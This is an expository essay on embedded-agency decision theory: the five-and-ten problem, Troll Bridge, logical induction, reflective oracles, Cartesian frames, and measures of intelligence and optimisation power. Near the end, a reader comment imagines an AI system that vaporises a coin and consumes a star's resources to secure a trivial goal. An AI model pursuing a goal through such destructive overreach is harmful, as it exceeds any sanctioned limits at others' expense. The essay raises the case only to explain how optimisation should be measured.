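Taylor had described the difficulty in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and Emmy knows her source code and is certain she will take the $5. To evaluate taking the $10, EDT then has to divide zero by zero. Depending on how her program handles undefined answers, she may take the $5 every time, which would justify her certainty.

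CDT always gives Emmy an answer. It treats a choice as an intervention on a graph of causes and effects. We cut the arrows into her action, set the action by hand and follow the arrows out of it. In the imagined world her program still runs, but we ignore its output. CDT then correctly favours the $10.

Taylor points out a problem with this. In a deterministic universe, Emmy would break a law of physics by doing what her program rules out. Usually this doesn't matter, but suppose a demon will destroy the universe if it sees a violation of physical law. The demon never acts, because no violation ever happens. But if Emmy is certain that she will take the $5, CDT implies that taking the $10 would destroy the universe, so she has a strong reason to take the $5.

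Intervening on the graph also changes only one agent's action, which is why CDT gives weight to impossible outcomes in which the twins in the twin prisoner's dilemma choose differently. FDT intervenes on the output of the decision function, which both twins share. But a program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, and separating it from the rest of mathematics is harder than cutting an arrow in a graph.

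Taylor's own repair keeps EDT. She noticed that the bad outcome is very fragile, because if Emmy gives taking the $10 any nonzero probability, her estimate of what it would bring is exactly right. Taylor therefore allows Emmy only beliefs that are a limit of beliefs in which every action has some probability. The $10 is the better choice under each of those beliefs, so it is the better choice at the limit too. Game theorists use a similar idea when they ask whether an equilibrium would survive if players occasionally chose an action by mistake. The construction relies on an idealised oracle that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Taylor left open whether it could be combined with logical uncertainty, and whether a version of Troll Bridge would defeat it.

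### Keeping the agent unsure of itself

Emmy's proof that the $10 is worthless depends on her being able to establish that she won't take it. The simplest of several remedies is to point out that no real machine can be certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that being unsure doesn't make her expectations reasonable. Imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would probably do many other harmful things. So it keeps left because it expects the right path to go badly, and that expectation, though well defined, contains no information about the right path itself.

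Slepnev's remedy, "playing chicken", delays the agent's knowledge of its own action. If Emmy proves that she won't take a certain action, she takes it at once. As long as her axioms are consistent, she therefore can't prove in advance that she won't take the $10, so the proof that taking it is worthless fails. In a version for agents that use probabilities, the agent takes any action to which it assigns probability zero.

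Random exploration goes further by making Emmy try different actions. On every occasion she takes each action with at least a small probability, and over many similar games she learns what each one leads to. She must not be able to foresee when she is about to explore, or she could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing from them about the rest. The drawback is that some actions are too dangerous to try even once.

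A less obvious problem is that exploration shows what happens when Emmy does something *unexpectedly*. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of applying for a job as a security guard when the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. An applicant who steals only as a rare random experiment may well be hired and get away with it, but one who steals routinely won't get the job. The experiments would suggest that stealing pays, which is false when stealing is a habit.

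The five-and-ten problem can be altered to show the same thing. Suppose a predictor that knows no more about Emmy than she does pays her a $100 bonus if it expects her to take the $5. Her random experiments don't affect its forecast, so she always finds the $10 worth $5 more. She learns to take the $10, and she loses the bonus because the predictor expects this.

### Troll Bridge

Emmy wants to cross a river. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10 to her and wading through the stream is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if and only if she crosses it for a bad reason, and that outcome is worth −10 to her. In the simplest version, her reason counts as bad if her axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent, meaning they prove a contradiction. Almost nobody thinks they do, so the bridge is almost certainly safe.

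Emmy again searches for proofs and crosses only if she can prove that crossing is worth more than wading. Let *Q* be the sentence "if Emmy crosses, she gets −10".

1. Suppose *Q* is provable, and suppose Emmy crosses.
2. She must have proved that crossing is worth more than 0. Her axioms therefore prove both that crossing gets her −10 and that it gets her more than 0.
3. Her axioms also prove that she crosses, because they can verify any completed run of a program. So they prove a contradiction.
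4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and she gets −10.
5. So if *Q* is provable, *Q* is true. By Löb's theorem, *Q* is provable.
6. Emmy finds the proof and wades through the stream.

We can't fault this Emmy for wading. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so she could never have proved that the bridge was safe. But it is odd that she is *certain* it would blow up. She ought to be unsure, and she is certain only because crossing would show that her reasoning is broken.

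The agent may be right to take crossing as a bad sign, because an agent that demands proof before it acts could cross this bridge only if something had gone wrong with its logic. But the same reasoning would mislead a chess player. She would reject a move because only a terrible player would make it, and a terrible player would go on to lose. She can't tell whether the move is terrible until she has worked out where it leads.

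The problem gets worse if Emmy uses probabilities. Suppose she follows EDT, gives probability zero to whatever her axioms refute, and plays chicken. The troll now blows up the bridge if the chicken rule makes her cross. If *Q* is provable, she expects −10 from crossing, so only the chicken rule could make her cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So *Q* is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, so Emmy refuses to cross.

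This time she is plainly wrong. If she thought there was a 1 per cent chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 to her. But she never weighs the risk, because she is sure that crossing would lead to an explosion. She would still refuse if the explosion reduced her utility by only a millionth of a unit. She can make this mistake without being logically omniscient, as long as she accepts the proofs she finds and eventually finds this one.

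Troll Bridge therefore counts against the chicken rule as a remedy for the five-and-ten problem. The rule protects Emmy from spurious proofs that she should take the $5, but it also gives the troll something to punish. Random exploration doesn't help, because the troll can treat a random crossing as another bad reason for crossing. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely for years, then find the proof and never cross again.

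### Does Troll Bridge separate EDT from its rivals?

Demski told Carlsmith and Beckstead that he thought Troll Bridge was needed to make EDT and CDT really differ. An EDT agent evaluates crossing by adding "I cross" to what it already knows and seeing what follows, so once it has proved *Q*, it expects an explosion. An agent with a separate set of counterfactuals can accept *Q* as a material conditional and still hold that if it *were* to cross, the bridge would stand. A proof of *Q* would then not stop it from crossing for a good reason, so "if *Q* is provable, *Q* is true" no longer follows, and without that premise Löb's theorem can't be used to prove *Q*.

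This is a better form of the smoking lesion problem. The act is again a sign of something wrong inside the agent, but the tickle defence doesn't help, because Emmy's knowledge of her own code produces the proof.

Demski has also suggested how EDT might avoid the Troll Bridge argument. In the discussion of Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, he agrees that ordinary conditional probability behaves too much like the material conditional to stop the argument, because it is usually defined as a ratio, the probability of both events divided by the probability of the condition. Some philosophers, including Alan Hájek, treat conditional probability as basic instead. Demski claims that an agent that does this could reason much as EDT does and still handle both Troll Bridge and the five-and-ten problem. If so, success on Troll Bridge depends on how an agent supposes that it acts,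 and an EDT agent could succeed or fail. Demski did not give a worked-out theory to support this claim, and the agent would still need some way to form its basic conditional beliefs.

Learning them is difficult. Emmy could use the conditional probabilities of a logical inductor, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented in *Logical Induction* (2016). These probabilities come from something like a betting market. Suppose one very rich trader bets that if Emmy takes the $10, she will get nothing. The bet moves the market price, and Emmy believes the new price and takes the $5. The bet is then void because its condition wasn't met, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat it every day indefinitely. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* makes the general point that conditional expectations may be nonsense for an action the agent almost certainly won't take.

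### Attempts to define a logical counterfactual

Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) gives a clear account of what is missing. A robot learns that its source code is *A*. It believes it can do X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs *A* on the same observations and finds, as it must, that *A* outputs X. If the robot still maintains that it could have done Y, it has to describe a world in which *A* outputs Y, and that world contradicts itself. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would happen in such a world.

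The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists analyses based on conditional probability and on causal models among the more recent philosophical accounts of ordinary counterfactuals. These correspond to how EDT and CDT, respectively, evaluate the choice between the two bills. Demski and Garrabrant think that the need to reason about logical impossibilities rules out most existing accounts.

Taylor doubts that anyone will find a good account, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction. She considers two ways to do without such an account. The first is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. On this view, Emmy has several options only in the sense that she doesn't yet know which she will take, and she can use material conditionals until she knows. Taylor held this view for a time. It makes spurious proofs possible again if Emmy learns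 too early what she will do. It also makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, because an observer with more computing power may see no choice where the agent saw two options.

She came to prefer the idea that Emmy's source code depends on her policy. If Emmy had taken the other bill, she would have been running a different program and would have seen different code when she looked. That world is coherent, but the idea has the drawback that what Emmy sees today can depend on what she would do tomorrow.

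Demski objected that a coherent world may still be irrelevant. Suppose an agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times, and going left has always paid $10. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having a program that goes right despite that experience. The most likely world containing such a program may be very different from ours, and going right might pay $100 there. The agent would then go right because of a payoff in a world it doesn't live in. Taylor replied that the alternative is even stranger, because the agent would have to imagine a perfect maximiser of money taking the smaller bill. Demski came to find her proposal more plausible, but still expected it to fail on cases like his.

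In *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Finnveden (2019) thought it unclear whether logical counterfactuals have a natural solution. An arbitrary solution would cause trouble, because some theories recommend cooperating only if the agents know that they all reason in sufficiently similar ways. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied that the whole approach was confused, because it takes the agent's model of the world as given and addresses only how to choose, whereas agents have to learn their models. An agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly can learn to take one box without any theory of impossible worlds. Demski agreed that learning and choosing should be treated together. But agents learn from actions they have tried, and in both the security guard and troll cases, trying an action teaches the agent the wrong lesson about it.

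More recent work has also moved from proofs towards probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent will preserve its own properties over time. Löb's theorem had long blocked progress on this question for agents that must prove their actions are good. The paper sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of UDT. Using probabilities helps there, but Troll Bridge gives reason to doubt that it is enough for an agent to work out what would happen if it took a different action.

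Demski and Garrabrant say they study agents who know their own actions because such agents expose a confusion about what it means for an action to have consequences. None of these researchers is worried that a future machine will pick up the wrong banknote. Choosing means comparing several actions, but if the agent is a deterministic program, its own code rules out all but one of them. Only Fallenstein's satisficer avoids this difficulty, because it doesn't compare actions.

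The right counterfactuals look obvious to us because we wrote the problem as two programs, which separated Emmy from the rest of her world and let us swap in a different agent. Emmy doesn't have this view of herself. Demski and Garrabrant consider whether counterfactuals are something agents invent, with no correct answers, but they don't think this removes the puzzle, because people clearly do something when they decide, and it works. Someone asked what would happen if she took the $5 might say that she would have to be blind. That is an absurd prediction about herself, much like Emmy's about the $10, but she still takes the $10 without difficulty.

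## Replacing the failed assumption with a formal model

Emmy still has no agreed way to work out what she would get by taking the other bill. Researchers have made more progress on some of AIXI's other assumptions by building formal models that each drop one. Logical induction drops the assumption of unlimited computation. Reflective oracles let agents model other agents as large as themselves. Cartesian frames treat the boundary between agent and environment as a choice, and embedded universal predictive intelligence has the agent predict its own actions along with everything else.

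### Logical induction

Someone can know the definition of pi without having computed a particular digit. Garrabrant and colleagues model such a person's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the probability the person assigns to the claim. A slow but reliable program, called the deductive process, prints proofs over time. The prices change daily, and they are good if they predict what the program will eventually print.

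An older argument for ordinary probability is that a rational person's betting odds should never guarantee a gambler a profit. Logical induction weakens this requirement, because a gambler with unlimited computing power could always compute the digit before betting. It considers only efficient traders, which are programs that use the prices so far to choose each day's trades, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. An outcome counts as possible if it settles the open claims in a way that is consistent with the proofs so far. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them.

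Suppose traders can bet on whether digit number 10<sup>100</sup> of pi is a 7, and on an endless list of similar claims about later digits. No efficient trader can compute these digits in time to bet on them. Suppose also that a tenth of them are 7s, in no pattern that such a trader could spot. If the price were always 30 cents, a trader could sell one share in each claim and pay out a dollar one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents per claim. By betting small amounts and waiting for the deductive process to settle each claim, it could limit its losses while its winnings grew for ever. If the price were always 4 cents, a trader could buy instead and make an average of 6 cents per claim. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents in the long run. Once the deductive process has printed a digit, the price of the claim about it moves to a dollar or to zero.

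Prices of related claims must also be consistent. Suppose the shares for the ten possible values of a digit cost 8 cents each. A trader who buys all ten pays 80 cents and is certain to collect a dollar. If such bargains kept appearing, the trader could exploit the market, so the ten prices must eventually add up to about a dollar, even while nobody knows the digit.

The main theorem, which also appears in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), states that for any deductive process there is a computable sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion. The proof constructs one:

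1. List all the efficient traders, and include each of them once with every possible budget, so that no copy can lose more than its budget.
2. Combine these copies into one large trading firm. The firm lets the *k*-th trader start on day *k* and gives later traders smaller stakes.
3. Each day, set prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, however the open claims turn out.

Suppose some efficient trader could exploit these prices. Its losses have a limit, so one of its copies has a budget large enough never to interfere with its trades, and that copy would exploit the prices too. The other copies can lose only a limited amount in total, so the firm would also exploit the prices, which contradicts step 3.

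*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes logical induction as a partial solution. Its guarantees concern the long run and set no useful deadline for a given price to become sensible, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The criterion also doesn't stop the rich trader from using void bets to put Emmy off the $10. She needs reasonable beliefs about actions she won't take, and logical induction explains only how she can have them about facts she hasn't computed.

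### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

Emmy can be unsure about a program she is too slow to run. When she and another agent try to predict each other, extra speed doesn't help, because a full simulation of the other agent has to include its simulation of her.

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin. Emmy wins if the coins match, and Max wins if they differ. If each could work out the other's move and respond to it, Emmy would copy Max and Max would do the opposite of Emmy, which is impossible. Game theorists avoid this by letting players choose probabilities, and the only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano object that this treats players as special. A game theorist has to list the players in advance, although real players are physical things, no different in kind from rocks or clouds.

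They replace the special objects with ordinary programs that can consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" The program in question may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly *p*, in which case it may answer at random.

The random answers prevent a paradox. Meulemans and colleagues describe a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. To be consistent, the oracle must answer by tossing a fair coin, which makes the probability exactly one half.

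Emmy and Max can now be programs that output 1 for heads. Emmy queries whether Max plays heads with probability above one half, and plays heads if the answer is yes. Max makes the same query about Emmy, and plays tails if the answer is yes.

- If Max's probability of heads were above one half, Emmy would always play heads. Max would then always play tails, so his probability of heads would be zero.
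- If it were below one half, Emmy would always play tails. Max would then always play heads, so his probability would be one.

Max's probability of heads must therefore be exactly one half, and the same reasoning applies to Emmy's. The equilibrium follows from the requirement that the oracle's answers be true of programs that use them, not from an instruction in either program to toss a coin.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist, but more than one oracle can satisfy the definition. If Emmy and Max both wanted their coins to match, each would play whatever the oracle forecast for the other, and the oracle could consistently forecast heads for both or tails for both. They would coordinate only because they consulted the same oracle. Mutual prediction alone doesn't lead to cooperation either. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that plays its best reply to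 a forecast of the other player will defect, just as CDT recommends.

So far Emmy and Max know which programs they are facing. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who have to learn this over many rounds. If each player initially gives the other's actual strategy some positive probability, their play will come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone. This condition is the "grain of truth" that AIXI lacks when it plays against another AIXI.

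This condition is surprisingly hard to satisfy. Suppose Emmy believes that Max always plays heads or always plays tails, and Max believes the same about her. After one round, each thinks they know the other's strategy and plays the best reply to it. Both are then following strategies that depend on the first round, which neither of them considered. We can add such strategies to the ones each player considers, but the best replies may then change and fall outside the larger set. We need a set of strategies that contains the best replies of players who consider every strategy in it.

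Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein built such a set in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Each hypothesis in the set is a program with access to a reflective oracle. A version of AIXI that considers all of these programs can run on a machine with the same oracle, so it appears among the hypotheses of other agents like it. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so an algorithm can at least approach their answers.

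Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor developed this work further in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). In extensive-form games, players may move in turn and may not see everything that has happened. For any computable game of this kind, they construct limit-computable strategies that have a grain of truth. Some of these strategies approach a Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know the rules of the game. They do so by Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the player try things it would otherwise avoid.

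All these results require the agents to share one oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency", because the oracle fixes in advance what each agent will predict about the others. Two real programs by different developers have no shared oracle, and nobody has shown how they could reach consistent predictions without one.

### Cartesian frames

In matching pennies, Emmy and Max are separate programs, so the boundary between them is clear. Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in 2020 for cases where nobody has drawn such a boundary yet. The name refers to Descartes, who separated the mind from the physical world.

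*Cartesian Frames* (2021) defines a frame by three things: a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of options for the environment, and a rule that gives the outcome *a* · *e* for every pair of options. The outcomes come from a fixed set *W* of possible worlds. We can write a frame as a matrix, as in this one for the woman with the umbrella:

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes the umbrella** | She walks dry under it | She carries it for nothing |
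| **She leaves it** | She gets soaked | She walks dry with free hands |

The same four worlds fit other frames. If we swap the rows and columns, the weather becomes the agent and the woman becomes its environment. A matrix with four rows and one column treats the woman and the weather together as the agent. A matrix with one row and four columns leaves the agent with nothing to decide. The definition allows all of these, so anyone using it has to choose the boundary between agent and environment.

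Once we have chosen a matrix, we can use it to work out what the agent can do. The woman controls whether she carries the umbrella, because one row guarantees that she does and the other guarantees that she doesn't. She can prevent herself from getting soaked by taking the umbrella, but she can't ensure that she gets soaked, because it might not rain. An agent can observe an event if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of doing the first if the event happens and the second if it doesn't. The woman can't observe the rain, because no row represents taking the umbrella only if it rains. If she had a window, the matrix would have that row and another for taking the umbrella only if it doesn't rain, making four in total.

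One consequence is that no agent can both control and observe the same event if its environment has at least one option. If the woman could both control and observe whether she carries the umbrella, she would have the option "if I carry it, leave it; if I don't carry it, take it". No possible world could be the outcome of that option, because she would carry the umbrella exactly when she didn't. In the five-and-ten problem, Emmy may learn which bill she will take before she has chosen, but in a Cartesian frame she can't observe her choice and still control it.

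*Cartesian Frames* also describes how to compare frames by means of a morphism, which translates between their options. A morphism from a frame (*A*, *E*, ·) to a frame (*B*, *F*, ⋆) is a pair of functions, *g* from *A* to *B* and *h* from *F* to *E*, such that

$$g(a) \star f \;=\; a \cdot h(f) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ in } A \text{ and } f \text{ in } F$$

If there is a morphism from one frame to another, the second agent can do at least as much as the first. For example, if the woman's doctor forbids her to go out without an umbrella, her frame has only the "take" row. There is a morphism from that frame to the full matrix, because she can still take the umbrella when she is free to leave it. Mathematicians had already studied these structures as Chu spaces, so much of the theory was available from the start.

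The paper uses Newcomb's problem as an example, with one row for taking one box and another for taking both. The definition requires a possible world in every cell. If the predictor is perfect, no possible world fits the two cells where the forecast is wrong. We can still draw a frame with a single column, in which taking one box gives $1,000,000 and taking both gives $1,000. This counts the forecast as part of what Emmy chooses, as FDT does. A defender of CDT can instead keep the four cells by adding the two impossible worlds to *W*. The definition shows where the two sides disagree but gives no reason to prefer either frame.

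Cartesian frames also have no rule for distinguishing real agents from things like the weather, and they contain no probabilities, utilities or account of how an agent works out what to do. Within any single frame, every option of the agent can be combined with every option of the environment, so the agent is as separate from its world as Alexei is from his video game.

### Embedded universal predictive intelligence

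Meulemans and colleagues started from a practical problem with most methods for training AI agents by reward, which assume that the environment will keep behaving as it has. This assumption fails when the environment contains other agents that are also learning. To predict those agents well, an agent has to take into account that they are predicting it, so it has to model itself.

In their framework, a hypothesis is a "universe", a process that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Joint AIXI uses the same kind of hypothesis.

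Let *h* be the history so far, *a* an action the agent is considering, and *e* a percept that might follow. Each universe λ has a weight *w*, which is its current probability. The agent's prediction is

$$\rho(e \mid h,a) \;=\; \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h,a)\,\lambda(e \mid h,a), \qquad w(\lambda \mid h,a) \;\propto\; w(\lambda \mid h)\,\lambda(a \mid h)$$

Under the second expression, a universe gains weight if it made the action likely. To evaluate an action, the agent works out which universes it would probably be in if it took that action, and then what would happen in them. It chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, acts, and updates its beliefs on both the action and the percept.

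These calculations need two conditions. One is a "grain of uncertainty": the agent must give every possible history a nonzero probability, including those in which it takes an action it expects to avoid. Emmy then never has to divide zero by zero when she considers the other bill. An agent can meet this condition by including, among the universes it considers possible, one in which everything happens at random. For agents that have become certain of their own actions, Meulemans and colleagues use limits of beliefs that meet the condition, much as Taylor did in her repair of EDT.

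The other condition, the grain of truth, here requires the agent's hypotheses to include the actual universe with the agent inside it, which joint AIXI's do not. If the condition holds, the agent's predictions of itself and of everyone else converge to the truth. Reflective oracles can provide such a set of hypotheses, but when a program might never produce an output, they can arbitrarily assign the probability of no output to 0 or 1, as if the program had output that value. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative that avoids this, the reflective universal inductor, whose oracle answers questions about the agent's own prediction ρ. With this alternative, however, all agents must start with the same prior beliefs. They can also consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they can only approximate planning over an unlimited future.

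#### How two agents come to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues use a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player cares only about the current round. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The players are identical but don't know it. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's strategy as an independent draw from a long list.

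If the other player is a copy, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. If the strategies are independent, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. So each player cooperates when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

Suppose α is 0.3. Both players defect in the first round, and each sees the other defect. If half of the listed strategies (by weight) start by defecting, this raises the probability that the other player is a copy to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46 per cent. Both players defect again. If a quarter of the strategies (by weight) defect in both rounds, the probability rises to about 63 per cent, and both players cooperate from the third round on.

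They need not start with a high value of α, but it can be too low. Let *m* be the share of listed strategies that defect for ever against someone who always defects. The players eventually cooperate if

$$\alpha \;>\; \frac{m}{1+m}$$

and otherwise they defect for ever. If *m* is 10 per cent, α has to be above about 9.1 per cent.

The general theorem is that agents of this kind, playing a repeated game with known rewards, approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best by its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Cooperation between twins can be such an equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium.

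Agents that leave themselves out of their model of the world can also learn to cooperate. Such an agent might give some probability to the hypothesis that its own move causes its opponent to make the same one. The threshold for cooperation is the same, even though the agent is wrong about the cause. Meulemans and colleagues point out that in their general setting, where agents have to learn how the environment works, the two kinds of agent have the same possible subjective equilibria. Their framework adds a better reason to start with a high α. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so Occam's razor favours it. They prove that a simplicity prior of the kind AIXI uses, when applied to whole universes, always links the agent's properties with those of its environment.

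#### Why the agents reason evidentially

These agents follow a form of EDT, since they treat their own actions as evidence about which universe they are in. Meulemans and colleagues chose EDT partly because it makes cooperation possible where CDT rules it out. They also note that current AI models work similarly, estimating conditional probabilities with no easy way to represent an intervention from outside. They argue that CDT suits an agent acting on a system from outside, whereas an embedded agent's decision is one of the events in the universe it is predicting. They set FDT aside as hard to formalise, and claim to capture much of its behaviour without logical counterfactuals, with agents that act as if they were choosing which universe to live in.

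The prospect of cooperation will not persuade a defender of CDT, who already grants that cooperative twins end up richer. The design also has EDT's weakness in XOR blackmail. Its agents update on what they observe and then condition on their actions, so one that understood the rule behind the termite letter would pay.

The five-and-ten problem can also return. Suppose Emmy believes that taking the $10 would be strong evidence that she lives in a universe where the $10 is worthless. She takes the $5, receives $5 as expected, and never finds out that she was wrong. The grain of uncertainty gives her some expectation about the $10, but it can still be absurd. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic. They prove that in their general setting, for any environment and any set of deterministic strategies, some beliefs make those strategies a subjective embedded equilibrium. They also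 prove that an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to find its best strategy even when it has a grain of truth. Deliberate exploration might help, but an agent that explores at random may disable itself.

Meulemans and colleagues' agents are uncomputable, and any practical version will probably lack a grain of truth. The researchers don't know how quickly the benefits fade as the approximation gets worse. They also leave open how an agent could safely change its own goals or the way it makes decisions.

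### Which repairs came from decision dilemmas

| Repair | Assumption dropped | Main result | Still unsolved | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Computation is free | Computable prices that no efficient trader can exploit | Beliefs about actions not taken; speed | Logical uncertainty |
| Reflective oracles | The agent is larger than what it models | Consistent mutual prediction, with a grain of truth | Agents must share an oracle | Game theory and universal AI |
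| Cartesian frames | The agent's boundary is given | Definitions of control and observation for any chosen boundary | How to choose the boundary | Embedded agency in general |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | The agent predicts only its percepts | Accurate self-prediction; cooperation between similar agents | Dogmatic beliefs; computability | Learning among many agents |

As far as the published work shows, none of these models came directly out of decision dilemmas, which weakens the case for studying them. Reflective oracles come closest, because matching pennies is a small problem in which an assumption about prediction visibly fails. But matching pennies is a standard example in game theory, and the grain-of-truth problem came from economists. Of the two most recent models, Cartesian frames uses Newcomb's problem and the model by Meulemans and colleagues uses the twin dilemma,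 both mainly as illustrations or tests.

Logical induction is harder to classify. Its stated subject is how to reason without knowing all the consequences of what one knows, a problem that also arises outside decision theory. But Dai's first version of UDT had already needed such a theory, and Bensinger has claimed that trying to turn decision theories into algorithms helped with logical uncertainty. Many of the same people worked on both subjects, and a paper's introduction may not record what first motivated the work.

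The models that grew directly out of dilemmas (UDT, FDT and the proof-searching agents) are less finished than the four in the table. UDT and FDT still lack full formal definitions, and the proof-searching agents are precisely defined but take the wrong bill in the five-and-ten problem. The dilemmas have been more useful for finding what the newer models leave out than for producing models. For instance, the five-and-ten problem shows that neither logical induction nor the framework of Meulemans and colleagues ensures that Emmy has sensible beliefs about the bill she leaves behind.

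## Using the results to define optimisation and intelligence

Bensinger wrote in 2019 that resolving confusions about decisions would help "clarify a lot of questions about how optimization works". We can test this claim on researchers' existing definitions of optimisation and intelligence. If he is right, the assumptions that fail in decision dilemmas should also cause problems in these definitions, and knowing about those failures should help someone repair the definitions.

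Demski and Garrabrant describe most optimisation as a variant of "arg max", which needs a function from actions to scores. An embedded agent has no such function, so in their view nobody can yet say, even in theory, what it means for such an agent to optimise.

### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) start from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and memory, so they do not list those abilities in the definition. The agent interacts with its environment as AIXI does. Its goal is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it.

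In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. An agent that keeps count of the results can do better if the coins are biased.

The measure adds up an agent's performance over every environment in a set *E*:

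$$\Upsilon(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent's policy, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ, so simpler environments count more. *E* contains every computable environment whose total reward stays within a fixed bound.

Suppose *E* held only two versions of the coin game. One has fair coins and takes 10 bits to describe. The other has coins that land heads 90 per cent of the time and takes 12 bits, so the fair version gets four times the weight. An agent that always guesses one head wins 50 per cent of rounds with fair coins and 18 per cent with biased ones, for a weighted average of 43.6 per cent. An agent that has learned to guess two heads when the coins are biased wins 81 per cent of those rounds, which raises the average to 56.2 per cent.

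Legg and Hutter considered giving less weight to later rewards, but any fixed discount rate limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. At a rate of 0.95 per round, the agent plans about 20 rounds ahead. Whatever the limit, some task requires planning further ahead. Bounding the total reward makes the discount rate unnecessary.

AIXI gets the highest possible score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the formula still measures intelligence if *E* is a narrower set of environments, so a tester can choose ones that are practical to run.

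Embeddedness causes a different problem, which a narrower *E* doesn't solve. Each environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept, given the actions and percepts so far. So before acting, all agents in the same environment must have the same chance of seeing any particular thing. But in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, an agent that would take only box B sees that it is full, and one that would take both boxes sees that B is empty, although neither has acted yet. No single environment μ can give both agents these percepts, so the dilemma is missing from *E*, and the score doesn't reflect how an agent would handle it.

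The original Newcomb's problem does fit, because μ can make the contents of box B depend on the agent's action. This gives the correct winnings but the wrong causal structure, because it treats the box as though someone filled it after the agent acted.

The measure also does not account for the resources an agent uses to think. Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be any function from histories to actions and leave open how it computes its actions. A program that takes a century over each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves at once. For an embedded agent, thinking uses time and energy in the environment it is trying to change.

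### Yudkowsky's optimisation power

Yudkowsky proposed a measure that applies to a single result. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he takes an agent's ranking of the possible outcomes and asks how likely it was that something at least as good would have happened without any optimisation:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) \;=\; -\log_2 P_0(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

The baseline *P*<sub>0</sub> gives the probability of each outcome without optimisation. If every outcome is equally likely, we can calculate optimisation power by counting the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Achieving the best of 1,024 outcomes represents 10 bits of optimisation power, and each further bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good.

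The measure is meant to help people recognise optimisation as well as quantify it. An outcome that would be very surprising without an optimiser is evidence of one. However, the observer has to know what the agent wanted, because any particular run of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, and somebody might have wanted exactly that run. Yudkowsky proposes attributing preferences to a process only if this improves our predictions by more than it complicates our theory.

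Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, so he doesn't equate it with a high optimisation score. Two reader comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* show why he needs the distinction. One imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account. The idiot can now bring about things that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Another imagined an AI system whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next toss. The system can score only about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then uses a whole star's resources to make sure the coin is gone.

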